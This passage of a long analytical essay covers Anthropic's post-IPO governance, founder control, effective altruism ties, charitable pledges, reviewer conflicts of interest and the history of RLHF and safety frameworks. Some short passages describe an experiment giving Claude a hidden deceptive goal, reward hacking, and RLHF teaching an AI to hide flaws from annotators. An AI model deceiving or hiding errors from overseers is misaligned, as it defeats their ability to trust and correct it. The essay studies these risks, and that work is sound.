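Cuéllar left the Trust in August 2026, after about seven months as a trustee, to become Anthropic's first global affairs chief. He reports to Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. Nothing suggests that he was lenient as a trustee, but trustees who may later want a senior job at the company are less independent than a rule against owning shares implies.

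The trustees' pay may also influence them. Anthropic told Vox in 2023 that it would be "modest". *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who put it at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Trustees serve one-year terms, so a trustee who wants to stay needs the other trustees' votes. But their pay does not rise with the share price, which removes the strongest reason to put revenue ahead of caution.

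### Founder control after the listing

By 2026 Anthropic had raised so much outside money that its founders owned little of the company. Dario and Daniela Amodei each held about 1.3% after the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). The other five founders had similar holdings, so the seven together owned about 9%. If the founders had not had special rights, public shareholders could easily have outvoted them.

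Before it listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, Anthropic created a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Founder LLC holds the share, and each founder who still works at Anthropic has one vote on how to use it. Selling more shares to the public cannot dilute the 50.1%. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, citing CNBC, adds that the prospectus states that the founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders.

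Special voting shares are common among technology companies. Mark Zuckerberg has more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15% of its shares. No single founder has that power at Anthropic, where Dario Amodei has one vote of seven. This partly addresses the fear of one-man control that Sutskever and Brockman raised with Musk in 2017. However, the seven founders left the same employer together, and two of them are siblings, so they may still agree on most things.

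The arrangement could also last a long time. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the arrangement ends about three years after fewer than three founders remain, so five of the seven would have to leave before that period began.

The Trust elects a majority of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the rest. Public shareholders therefore cannot elect a director whom both the Trust and the founders oppose. Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent) each own more of Anthropic than the seven founders combined, but their shares have no ordinary votes.

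If the trustees came to believe that the founders had abandoned safety, they could replace the directors they had appointed. The new majority could then dismiss Amodei, because the board chooses the chief executive. The founders could not use the Class F share to remove those directors in an ordinary vote. On paper, this is a stronger check than DeepMind's founders obtained from Google.

Anthropic also created Class E shares, which give employees votes on certain special matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. An employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more votes to staff who have given up some of their own gain from a higher share price, but they still work for the founders, and many chose Anthropic because they trusted its leaders.

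The Los Angeles Times calls the outcome of such a conflict one of the murkier parts of the structure. Altman returned to OpenAI in 2023 after the staff threatened to leave, which suggests that the written rules may not decide the outcome. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat and would also have votes.

*What should I say publicly about accountability*, by a business ethics professor, raised the concern before the listing that founder control might in effect surpass the Trust's. The professor still thought the Trust was the best mechanism left for holding the head of an AI company to the company's stated mission, but called this "faint praise". That seems about right, because the trustees can force a confrontation, which no outsider can do at most other AI companies, but can't be confident of winning it.

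### Anthropic and effective altruism

Anthropic does not describe itself as an effective altruist (EA) company. Daniela Amodei said in a 2025 interview that she did not identify with the term, which she thought was a bit outdated. The company had a practical reason to keep its distance from EA after FTX collapsed, because Sam Bankman-Fried, the best-known effective altruist in the world, was facing fraud charges and had led what was then Anthropic's largest funding round.

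Anthropic has been closely connected to effective altruism (EA) at every stage. EA donors led its first two funding rounds, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker sat on its board, and the first trustees included the head of an organisation that exists to support EA causes. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic.

Amodei's statement can still be honest. People often share a movement's ideas and have friends in it without wanting to be identified with it, and the founders never claimed to speak for EA. Anthropic also had about 5,300 employees by September 2026, many of whom will never have thought about EA. The board's and the Trust's ties to EA have also weakened since 2023.

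Amodei and Olah were publishing on AI safety five years before Anthropic existed, and Tallinn had funded the subject for even longer. They had already made up their minds about it, whether or not they were effective altruists, so Anthropic's decision to pay for alignment research is very weak evidence that the research is good.

### Whether the investors sped up the race

The more serious complaint from critics inside the AI safety community is that safety-minded investors helped create another competitor at the frontier of AI, and that more competition leaves every company less time to be careful. Benjamin Ross Hoffman had made the same charge against the grant to OpenAI, but the sums invested in Anthropic were larger, and the company was always meant to build advanced models.

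Events since 2021 partly support the critics. When Anthropic announced its Series A, it said it expected to focus on research in the immediate term. Two years later, according to Vox, a leaked investor presentation showed that the company wanted up to $5 billion for models that "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". Anthropic launched Claude only months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and WGCU says the two companies have been neck and neck ever since.

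Mowshowitz reads the prospectus more harshly. He thinks the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A company with that expectation is in a race to automate AI research, whatever its founders wanted. He also finds that Anthropic won't slow down alone, because it thinks any slowdown has to apply to the whole industry.

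Anthropic's defence is that safety research needs powerful models. Kaplan told Vox that the research was "very, very bottlenecked" by the lack of experiments on them. In 2023, for example, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the company, was designing a version of Claude with a harmless goal that users would know about and a hidden goal of saying "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to see whether RLHF, the standard training method, would remove the deception.

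Kaplan warned Hubinger not to assume the answer, because training might remove simple deception simply because it was inefficient. Hubinger replied that if the deception disappeared, he might only have failed to make a deceptive enough model. They could not have settled this by reasoning about a hypothetical system, and a weak model might have been incapable of sophisticated deception.

The experiment shows that researchers need access to capable models, but not that they need to own a company that competes to build the most capable ones. They might get access through an agreement with an existing laboratory, as outside evaluators sometimes do. But the laboratory can refuse or withdraw access, and people who had just left OpenAI had reason not to depend on its permission.

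The company also argues that it can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices. It says this works only if Anthropic remains commercially and technically important. That argument justifies nearly any amount of growth, so critics are right to ask what evidence would count against it.

Tallinn has said that he invested in Anthropic to displace other investors, so that shares would go to people who cared about safety instead of people who didn't. If Anthropic was going to raise $124 million anyway, his money only changed who owned the company, not its size, and perhaps made it easier for the founders to write a safety committee into the contract.

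This is plausible for the Series A. The team had worked on GPT-3, and Schmidt, who was not part of EA, was willing to invest. A venture capital firm might well have taken Tallinn's place, though perhaps at a lower valuation or on stricter commercial terms.

The argument is much less convincing for the Series B, which Tallinn joined but did not lead. Few investors in early 2022 would have offered around $500 million to a company with 40 employees and no product, especially for non-voting shares. If nobody else would have paid that much, FTX's money increased what Anthropic could spend and probably led to a powerful Claude sooner. Google's investment a year later isn't conclusive evidence that another investor would have paid as much, because Google was buying into a company that had already spent some of FTX's money.

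An investor who only displaced another buyer did not speed up AI, but also cannot take credit for the existence of Anthropic's alignment team. The remaining benefit comes from how a safety-minded shareholder used the shares. For the Series A holders, this was mostly the board seat and their consent to the committee that became the Trust, so the value of Tallinn's strategy now depends a good deal on whether the Trust can resist the founders he backed.

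## Money returning from Anthropic to AI safety work

Anthropic got much of its early funding from AI safety donors, and people it made rich may soon fund much of the field's research. The company went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its founders and many of its employees have promised to give away a large part of their shares, and two of its first investors were already among the main donors to AI safety.

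Little of this money is known to have reached a working charity. Where the number of shares is public, the table values them at the offer price.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | Position after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | About $112 billion | Voluntary, revocable pledges |
| Employees | About $20 billion | Pledges; most shares locked until spring 2027 |
| Company match | About $46 billion | Shares reserved until employees give |
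| Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion | Shares in a fund that Anthropic owns |
| Jaan Tallinn | $15.6 billion (Forbes' estimate) | An investment, not a pledge |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Billions; exact value not public | Transferred to an unnamed nonprofit in early 2025 |

The first four rows total about $248 billion, or about 16.5% of Anthropic's value. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* gives Anthropic's own figure as somewhat higher, at roughly 20% of its shares for the "public good".

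### The founders' pledges

Dario Amodei announced in a January 2026 essay that he and his co-founders would give away 80% of their wealth, and the prospectus repeated the promise in October. According to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, which cites Fortune, the prospectus calls the pledges voluntary and revocable. The founders have not said when they will give or to whom. A founder who backed out would be somewhat embarrassed, but a charity counting on the money would probably have no legal claim to it.

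The value of the pledges depends on Anthropic's share price. In February 2026, when private investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer calculated that the pledges were worth $37.8 billion. At the offer price they were worth $112 billion, 14 times what Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014. Soon after the listing, World Journal put them at about $150 billion. Their value roughly quadrupled in nine months although no one pledged more, and it could fall just as quickly.

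Financial Express found in the prospectus that donor-advised funds already hold 4.6 million shares that Amodei can vote. A donor to such a fund gives up ownership at once, usually for an immediate tax deduction, and later recommends which charities should receive the money. At $83 a share, these holdings are worth about $384 million. Amodei's right to vote the shares suggests but doesn't prove that they all came from him. If they did, he has given a little over 2% of his pledge. The funds may not have passed any of it on to charities yet.

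Each founder also sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, for roughly $280 million. They could give this money to charity now, but the pledge has no timetable.

The founders would lose very little control by giving away their shares. They hold 50.1% of the ordinary votes through a jointly owned company, and a founder can stay in it by keeping 2% of the shares he or she held at the listing. A founder could therefore give away 98% of those shares, far more than anyone has promised, and still help decide how to cast those votes.

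The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe" when giving away their fortunes, but he thinks the sense of danger around AI should make donors from Anthropic give faster. Transformer reported that Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and the philosopher Amanda Askell had also made a smaller commitment, the Giving What We Can pledge to donate a tenth of their income.

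### The employees' gifts and the company's match

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme in which they pledge shares to causes of their choice and the company adds more. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff. A longer-serving employee who gives $1 million in shares can therefore direct $4 million to charity, as long as the company's shares go to the causes the employee chose.

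Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that employees made before 30 September 2026. TechCrunch estimated the pledges at about $23 billion and the match at about $53 billion, using a share price of around $95. The company would therefore supply about 70% of the total, while employees would choose the recipients. Ordinary shareholders bear much of this cost because the new shares dilute their stakes. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic recorded a large non-cash expense for charitable giving in the figures it showed prospective investors.

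Anthropic's donation match is firmer than the founders' promise, because the company describes it as an obligation and has set the shares aside. But the match pays out only when employees keep their own pledges, and most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares before spring 2027. Some of the money will then go into donor-advised funds, where it can stay for years before reaching a charity.

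In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion in shares, but buyers reportedly had trouble finding willing sellers. Staff who expect the price to rise have a charitable reason to wait as well as a selfish one, since the same shares may fund more work later. But those who think AI could become dangerous within a few years have a reason to sell and donate sooner, because safety research has to be done in time to be useful.

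### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced in October that it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to its stockholders' approval. The fund now has nearly 850 million shares, which carry no votes while it holds them. Its stake can grow by another two percentage points when the company's valuation is more than 50% above its valuation at the offering, or about $124.50 a share, and again at later milestones.

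Legally, this money is still inside the company, because Anthropic owns all of the fund, which it set up as a limited liability company rather than a charitable foundation. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* explains that an American foundation must pay out a minimum share of its assets every year and file public tax returns. Anthropic's fund has neither duty. The company has promised to report on its activities and not to use the shares for lobbying or political donations, but Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, points out that the company still makes the decisions and "transparency is voluntary".

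The fund's first announced commitment is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers, about 0.3% of the fund's value at the offer price. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that the fund may also make large gifts to established nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. In October, Anthropic had said little about which causes it would favour. Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but said he would not get too excited until he saw "some evidence of what's actually happening".

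### The early investors' stakes

Tallinn's Anthropic shares may now be worth more than all the philanthropic money the AI safety field expects to receive over the next several years. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reports that Amodei approached him in early 2021 while looking for investors. Forbes estimates his stake at $15.6 billion, about 260 times the roughly $60 million he invested, even after later funding rounds reduced his share of the company.

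He has spent far less than that on the field. His contribution to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 is $34 million, about 0.2% of the estimated value of his Anthropic shares. Given his long record as a donor, he will probably give much more as he sells. But the timing can't be predicted from an estimate of his wealth, and he invested to keep the shares out of the hands of people who cared less about safety, which is also a reason not to sell them too quickly.

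Moskovitz and Tuna gave up their shares before the listing. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that they moved the stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. The shares have therefore already gone to a charity, while most of the money the founders pledged has not. But outsiders cannot tell whether the nonprofit has sold any of the shares or what it will do with the proceeds.

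The Anthropic shares could go to the Against Malaria Foundation under Coefficient Giving's new policy of passing on its shares in AI companies. Nobody has said publicly that the policy covers them. If it does, most of the money from an investment justified on AI safety grounds will be spent on mosquito nets.

Moskovitz responded to the listing by telling the Times that Anthropic and every other frontier company should slow down. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he said. He had been a board observer at Anthropic, able to attend board meetings but not vote, so he knew the company better than most shareholders did.

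In his statement, he conceded a point to the critics who said that safety-minded investors would speed up the race. He did not say he regretted the investment, and Anthropic might have found the money elsewhere. But he now thinks the company he helped fund at its start is doing what he invested to prevent. He can do little about it, because he no longer owns the shares, and the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust decide who sits on the board.

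### How much is meant for AI safety

No published figure shows what share of this money will go to AI safety. Anthropic and its founders have mostly named other uses for it. Besides the $200 million for research on workers, the company gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco, from outside the fund. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at least one co-founder would donate to the Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. In May 2026 Daniela Amodei told the Associated Press she expected Anthropic's success to bring more support for disease research and for sharing AI's prosperity around the world.

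Employees may choose differently. UA.News reports that TechCrunch interviewed staff and institutions and found that money is likely to go to groups associated with effective altruism and AI safety. Effective altruists also give a great deal to global health and animal welfare, so their donations don't all go to AI safety. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends charities that help the world's poor, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for such work. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* describes wild animal welfare groups that are also preparing for donations. Cameron Meyer Shorb, the director of one such group, Wild Animal Initiative, had been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees, but thought his contacts with their philanthropic advisers might matter more.

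Even a small share of the money the founders have promised to give away would change the AI safety field. If they kept their promise at the offer price, spread the $112 billion over 20 years and gave a tenth of it to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year, about as much as all the funders on Manifund's list gave in 2025. If they gave 1%, it would receive $56 million a year, which would make the founders a middle-sized funder.

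Spending so much money well could be harder than raising it, because the field is already short of people. In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project to detect new pathogens, argued from this kind of shortage that if much more money is coming, a dollar does more good before it arrives. The early dollar can help a group hire and train the people who will use the later money. By this reasoning, Anthropic's wealth gives other donors a reason to give sooner, before its employees have given anything.

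### Grantmakers who joined Anthropic

Money once moved from the AI safety community to Anthropic, and people have since been moving the same way. Holden Karnofsky, who had approved Open Philanthropy's grants, joined Anthropic in 2025. Financial Express notes that the shareholding listed for his wife, Daniela Amodei, includes options and stock units that belong to him, so he has his own financial interest in the company. After the offering, the listed holding was worth almost $20 billion at the offer price. If the couple gave away 80% of it, they would still have about $4 billion.

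Other grantmakers have made the same move. Catherine Olsson, who had worked on Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety, joined Anthropic in its first year. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher and senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, left in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. In his essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He joined the company believing that its work might end in disaster, which does not suggest that the job had biased him in its favor.

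These moves have an innocent explanation, because grantmakers who understand alignment are useful to a company that works on it, and few other employers need their expertise. The moves still create conflicts of interest in grantmaking. A programme officer who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to avoid offending it, and a nonprofit's director may find that a former funder is now an executive at the company the nonprofit is supposed to criticise. A handful of careers can't show how often these conflicts change decisions.

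### The problem of independent reviewers

Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, on 24 February 2026. According to Transformer, the policy recommends that leading AI companies commission independent bodies to review their safety claims, and says these bodies must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Two candidates are METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing AI companies.

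Karnofsky, who led the revision, pointed out a difficulty on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that many of Anthropic's employees belong socially to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best suited to act as reviewers.

An imaginary reviewer spends $20 million a year, $6 million of which comes from Anthropic employees. It owns no Anthropic shares, so on a literal reading it has no financial interest in the company. It then finds that Anthropic's safeguards are inadequate. If publishing this lowers the share price by 10%, and the employees keep giving the same number of shares, the reviewer loses $600,000. If they are offended and stop giving, it loses $6 million, or 30% of its budget. In this example, losing the donors' goodwill costs the reviewer ten times as much as the fall in the share price. The reviewer's director can work this out, so the financial pressure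 exists even if nobody makes a threat.

Donations from Anthropic employees might instead bias a reviewer against the company. Some employees joined because they are afraid of AI, and they might give to a reviewer because they want somebody to check their employer. A lenient report would disappoint them. But the reviewer can't be sure which kind of donor it has, and neither can outsiders who read a favourable report.

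Existing rules against taking money from AI companies do not fully solve this. METR says it accepts no payment from the companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access to their models and free computing credits. Such a rule keeps the company's own money out of the reviewer's budget, but an employee can still recommend a gift through a donor-advised fund unless the rule covers employees too.

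A reviewer could refuse all gifts from people who work at the companies it examines. That would be the cleanest solution, but the reviewer would forgo a lot of money if those people become the field's biggest new donors. Capping their gifts at a small share of its budget would cost less and still let it keep operating if they got angry and stopped giving. Pooled funds are a less certain remedy. Coefficient invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join funds for particular causes, and a donor in a pool has less power over any one grantee. But a pool can also hide where the money came from, so it would need to publish how much it had received from each company's staff.

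A very strict rule that barred reviewers whose donors have an interest in Anthropic would exclude every group that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports, because Tallinn owns Anthropic shares. The field is so small that the rule might exclude most of the experienced reviewers and leave the work to consultants who know less about the risks. A government agency funded by taxes or a levy on the whole industry would have less of a conflict, but it would need to hire people with the necessary skills.

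### Whether the field depends on Anthropic's shares

Some critics charge more broadly that Anthropic's money will shape what the whole field is willing to say. An EA Forum user predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". An article in Transformer calls it reasonable to suspect that little of the money from the sale of Anthropic's shares will go to groups such as MIRI and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. Uninvolved observers are hard to find. The same article discloses that Coefficient funds Transformer, and that Kaufman and Longview Philanthropy, another funder it discusses, have given money to the site's publisher.

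Manifund's forecast for 2026 gives a rough idea of how much funding might come from early investors in Anthropic. Macroscopic, formerly the Center for Emerging Risk Research, invested in Anthropic's first two rounds and is expected to give $100 million. Tallinn's $34 million brings the amount from these two early investors to $134 million, or about 7% of the expected total. The share rises to about 63% if one also counts Coefficient, because Moskovitz was an early investor too, and the rest of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money.

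The lower figure better estimates how much money a fall in Anthropic's shares would put at risk today, though it may still be too high. Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, and Tallinn was giving to AI safety before Anthropic existed. The higher figure is more relevant to influence, because a donor can feel loyal to a company he helped start even if his next grant doesn't depend on it.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Moskovitz's call for Anthropic to slow down makes this less plausible, and in 2023, two years after investing in Anthropic, Tallinn signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. A grantmaker may also refuse because it thinks protests don't work. Good Ventures' withdrawal from MIRI is weak support for the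 accusation, because Good Ventures stopped funding the LessWrong forum at the same time, and LessWrong does not campaign against Anthropic.

However, public statements are weak evidence of a donor's independence because they are easy to make. A large grant from Coefficient to a group whose success would damage Anthropic's business would be better evidence. In the post about reviewers, Karnofsky himself preferred approaches that help companies reduce risk in ways "that don't slow them down". Critics call this motivated reasoning. It could also be sound strategy, because a company is more likely to adopt a measure that doesn't slow it down, but one would expect a person in his position to favor it whether or not it was right.

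Groups expecting the money have drawn some lessons from the collapse of FTX. Shorb told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that his organisation might grow a lot but that he did not expect it to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role". Kaufman thinks Anthropic's gifts would be safer than FTX's even if the whole industry crashed, because employees earned their shares legitimately and no bankruptcy court would reclaim what they had already given. His argument is sound for money that charities have already received, but a crash could still hurt a group that has hired staff in expectation of a pledge.

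AI safety groups that hire in expectation of these gifts will depend on Anthropic before the money arrives. If the field doubles in size after 2027 with money from Anthropic employees, the growth will mainly show that people who already believed in the work became rich. Wolfolds warns that nonprofits tend to move their programmes "toward where the money is", so the field may also drift towards the kinds of research that Anthropic's staff find most useful.

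### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation already owns its fortune, a 26% stake in OpenAI that it received in the restructuring of October 2025. The New Indian Express puts the stake's value at that time at about $130 billion. At OpenAI's early 2026 valuation of $850 billion, it was worth about $220 billion, nearly twice the Anthropic founders' pledges at the offer price. Because the foundation is a charity, it can't take the money back as an Anthropic founder could.

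At the restructuring, the foundation announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience, but did not say how it would divide the money between them. AI resilience means technical protection against the harm AI might do, which the foundation compared to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet. This could include alignment research, but it could also mean better defences for hospitals and power grids, which would help even if nobody learned to control a superintelligent system.

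Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, about 0.1% of the value of the foundation's stake. The foundation has hired Jacob Trefethen, a former Coefficient grantmaker, for the life sciences, so it is recruiting from the same circle as Anthropic. Paul Christiano, now one of the foundation's directors, can judge alignment proposals better than most foundation directors.

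A nonprofit that took a large grant from OpenAI's foundation and then investigated OpenAI would be examining a company that its donor controls. This conflict is more direct than at Anthropic, where thousands of employees will make separate decisions about their gifts, even if many of them share friends and opinions. At OpenAI, one board controls both the company and the foundation's grants, and the foundation's stake in the company would lose value if a grantee's findings damaged the business.

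## Adoption by companies without these origins

Microsoft, Meta and Amazon did not grow out of the AI safety community. They were large businesses before alignment research had more than a few paid staff. Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, which became Meta, but he left the company before he began funding AI safety. If these companies took up alignment work because they found it useful, that would be closer to external validation of the work than anything OpenAI or Anthropic could do.

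Of the three companies, Meta was the most independent of the AI safety community, so its decisions are the most informative. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest early corporate investor, and Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, so both could learn about alignment from a partner with origins in that community. Meta had no such partner, and Yann LeCun, for many years its chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity.

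All three companies adopted training on human preferences because it made their products better. They published safety frameworks after governments asked them to.

### The 2017 experiments

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it a numerical reward for good behaviour. The score can serve as the reward in a video game, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg well. If the formula is careless, the agent can also earn reward without doing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the agent should learn its reward from people, and cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on the danger of reward hacking. Legg and Amodei were among the paper's six authors.

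Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and tries to maximise the reward predicted by a second neural network, the reward model.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit all the choices that people have made so far.

The reward model scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. If two clips have totals A and B, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is e^A / (e^A + e^B). Equal totals give 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

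The researchers tested the method on tasks that already had a reward formula, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agent beat a conventionally trained one at the driving game Enduro, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

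They then tried behaviour they had no formula for. They taught a simulated hopping robot to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time, using 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues credited a long line of academic research on learning from human ratings, and wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as papers by Riad Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014. They made this approach work with large neural networks and much harder tasks. The AI safety community can therefore take credit for making RLHF practical, but RLHF's success is weaker evidence for ideas that came only from that community.

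### InstructGPT

Five years later, OpenAI's alignment team applied the method to GPT-3, which predicted text well but often ignored what users asked for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers for the model to copy, then ranked answers the model produced. The team trained a reward model on these rankings, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

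The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only text the user supplied, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT did not improve significantly on GPT-3 in tests of bias.

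OpenAI hired the judges, and some of them had also supplied training data for the models. To check whether InstructGPT had only learned these judges' preferences, the team also used contractors who had supplied no training data. Those contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

The method also took little computing power. The final training runs for the largest model used about 1.8% as much as GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues called the extra burden of aligning a model its "alignment tax" and warned that companies might not adopt a method with a high one. If they were right, adoption is a poor test of safety. Companies will adopt a method that pleases customers and adds little burden whether or not it prevents a disaster, and they may not adopt a more burdensome method that would prevent one.

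### Meta's change of mind

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way as InstructGPT. Its success gave every competitor a commercial reason to copy the method. Meta did so with Llama 2, a family of downloadable models it released in July 2023.

Many of Meta's researchers at first preferred to train the model on good answers written by people. *Llama 2* (2023) says that reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability and seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" to language researchers. Meta's researchers changed their minds because it proved highly effective for the time and money it took. Even skilled annotators write answers of varying quality, and a model that copies them learns from their worst answers too. The researchers argued that people are more consistent when they only have to choose the better of two answers.

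Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons of its own and combined them with about 1.5 million from public collections, roughly 356,000 of which came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Because helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict, Meta trained a separate reward model for each. It trained the safety model partly on Anthropic's data on harmless answers.

Meta's adoption of RLHF is the closest alignment work has come to external validation. Its researchers were free to reject the method, and many initially preferred another, but they adopted it after seeing the results. Meta spent money on a safety reward model, although a company that sells advertising also has a commercial reason to avoid a chatbot that insults people or explains how to make a bomb.

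Microsoft's adoption was less independent, because it got its first RLHF models from OpenAI and built them into its own products in 2023. In 2024 it used direct preference optimisation on its smaller Phi-3 models, a related method that also learns from comparisons but does not need a separate reward model. Amazon also trained its Nova models, released in December 2024, on human preferences. Companies adopted RLHF without governments having to ask for it. By April 2026 it was the dominant technique for shaping a language model's behaviour after its initial training, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026).

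### Whether people can judge what they cannot do

RLHF's usefulness in current products does not show that it can control a system more capable than the people judging its outputs. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their work did not directly face problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

Meta's researchers pointed out that most people can appreciate and criticise art without being accomplished artists, so annotators can give useful feedback on writing better than their own. This is true of a poem, because the reader can see all of it. But an annotator who compares two long programs may miss a security flaw in one. If the flawed program looks neater, the annotator will prefer it, and the reward model will learn to score similar programs highly. This kind of training encourages an AI to hide its mistakes whenever hiding them is easier than avoiding them.

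Small versions of this problem appeared in the early experiments. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of what people wanted. One agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. InstructGPT sometimes hedged its answers to simple questions, which its team suspected was because they had told contractors to reward humility.

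More frequent feedback can fix a flaw, as it did in Pong, but only if people notice the flaw. Supporters of RLHF reply that it is one component of several proposals for supervising more capable systems. OpenAI had already used it to train a model to summarise whole books, even though such summaries are difficult to judge without reading the book. Whether such proposals will work is a research question, and chatbot sales provide little evidence because most customers want help with tasks whose results they can check.

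### Safety frameworks before the Seoul summit

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which safeguards it requires for models with dangerous capabilities. The idea came from the nonprofit METR, which in September 2023 was still called ARC Evals and was part of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described a policy in which a company would state which capabilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to go on deploying or enlarging its models until those protections improved. The company would also give outsiders a way to check that it was keeping its promises. METR hoped that adopting such a policy would strongly signal that a company would recognise danger and react to it.

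Anthropic published the first such policy that same month, according to AISafety.info's *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)*. It defined four levels of risk. Christiano also became one of Anthropic's first trustees that year, so the idea's source and its first adopter were closely connected. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. METR's August 2024 comparison of published policies covered only these three companies, all of which have community origins.

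The early argument over frameworks also took place largely within the community. A LessWrong topic page by elifland (2023), *Responsible Scaling Policies*, lists posts in the debate by Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger. It also lists a critical post, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, by Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI, a nonprofit that now rates companies' frameworks.

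### How governments spread them

The British and South Korean governments held a summit on AI in Seoul in May 2024. At the summit, sixteen companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve published policies in March 2025. Nine were new since METR's first comparison, including Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework and a draft from xAI. The timing strongly suggests that the summits caused most of the spread. Unlike with RLHF, there is no sign that these companies were planning to write frameworks because their customers wanted them.

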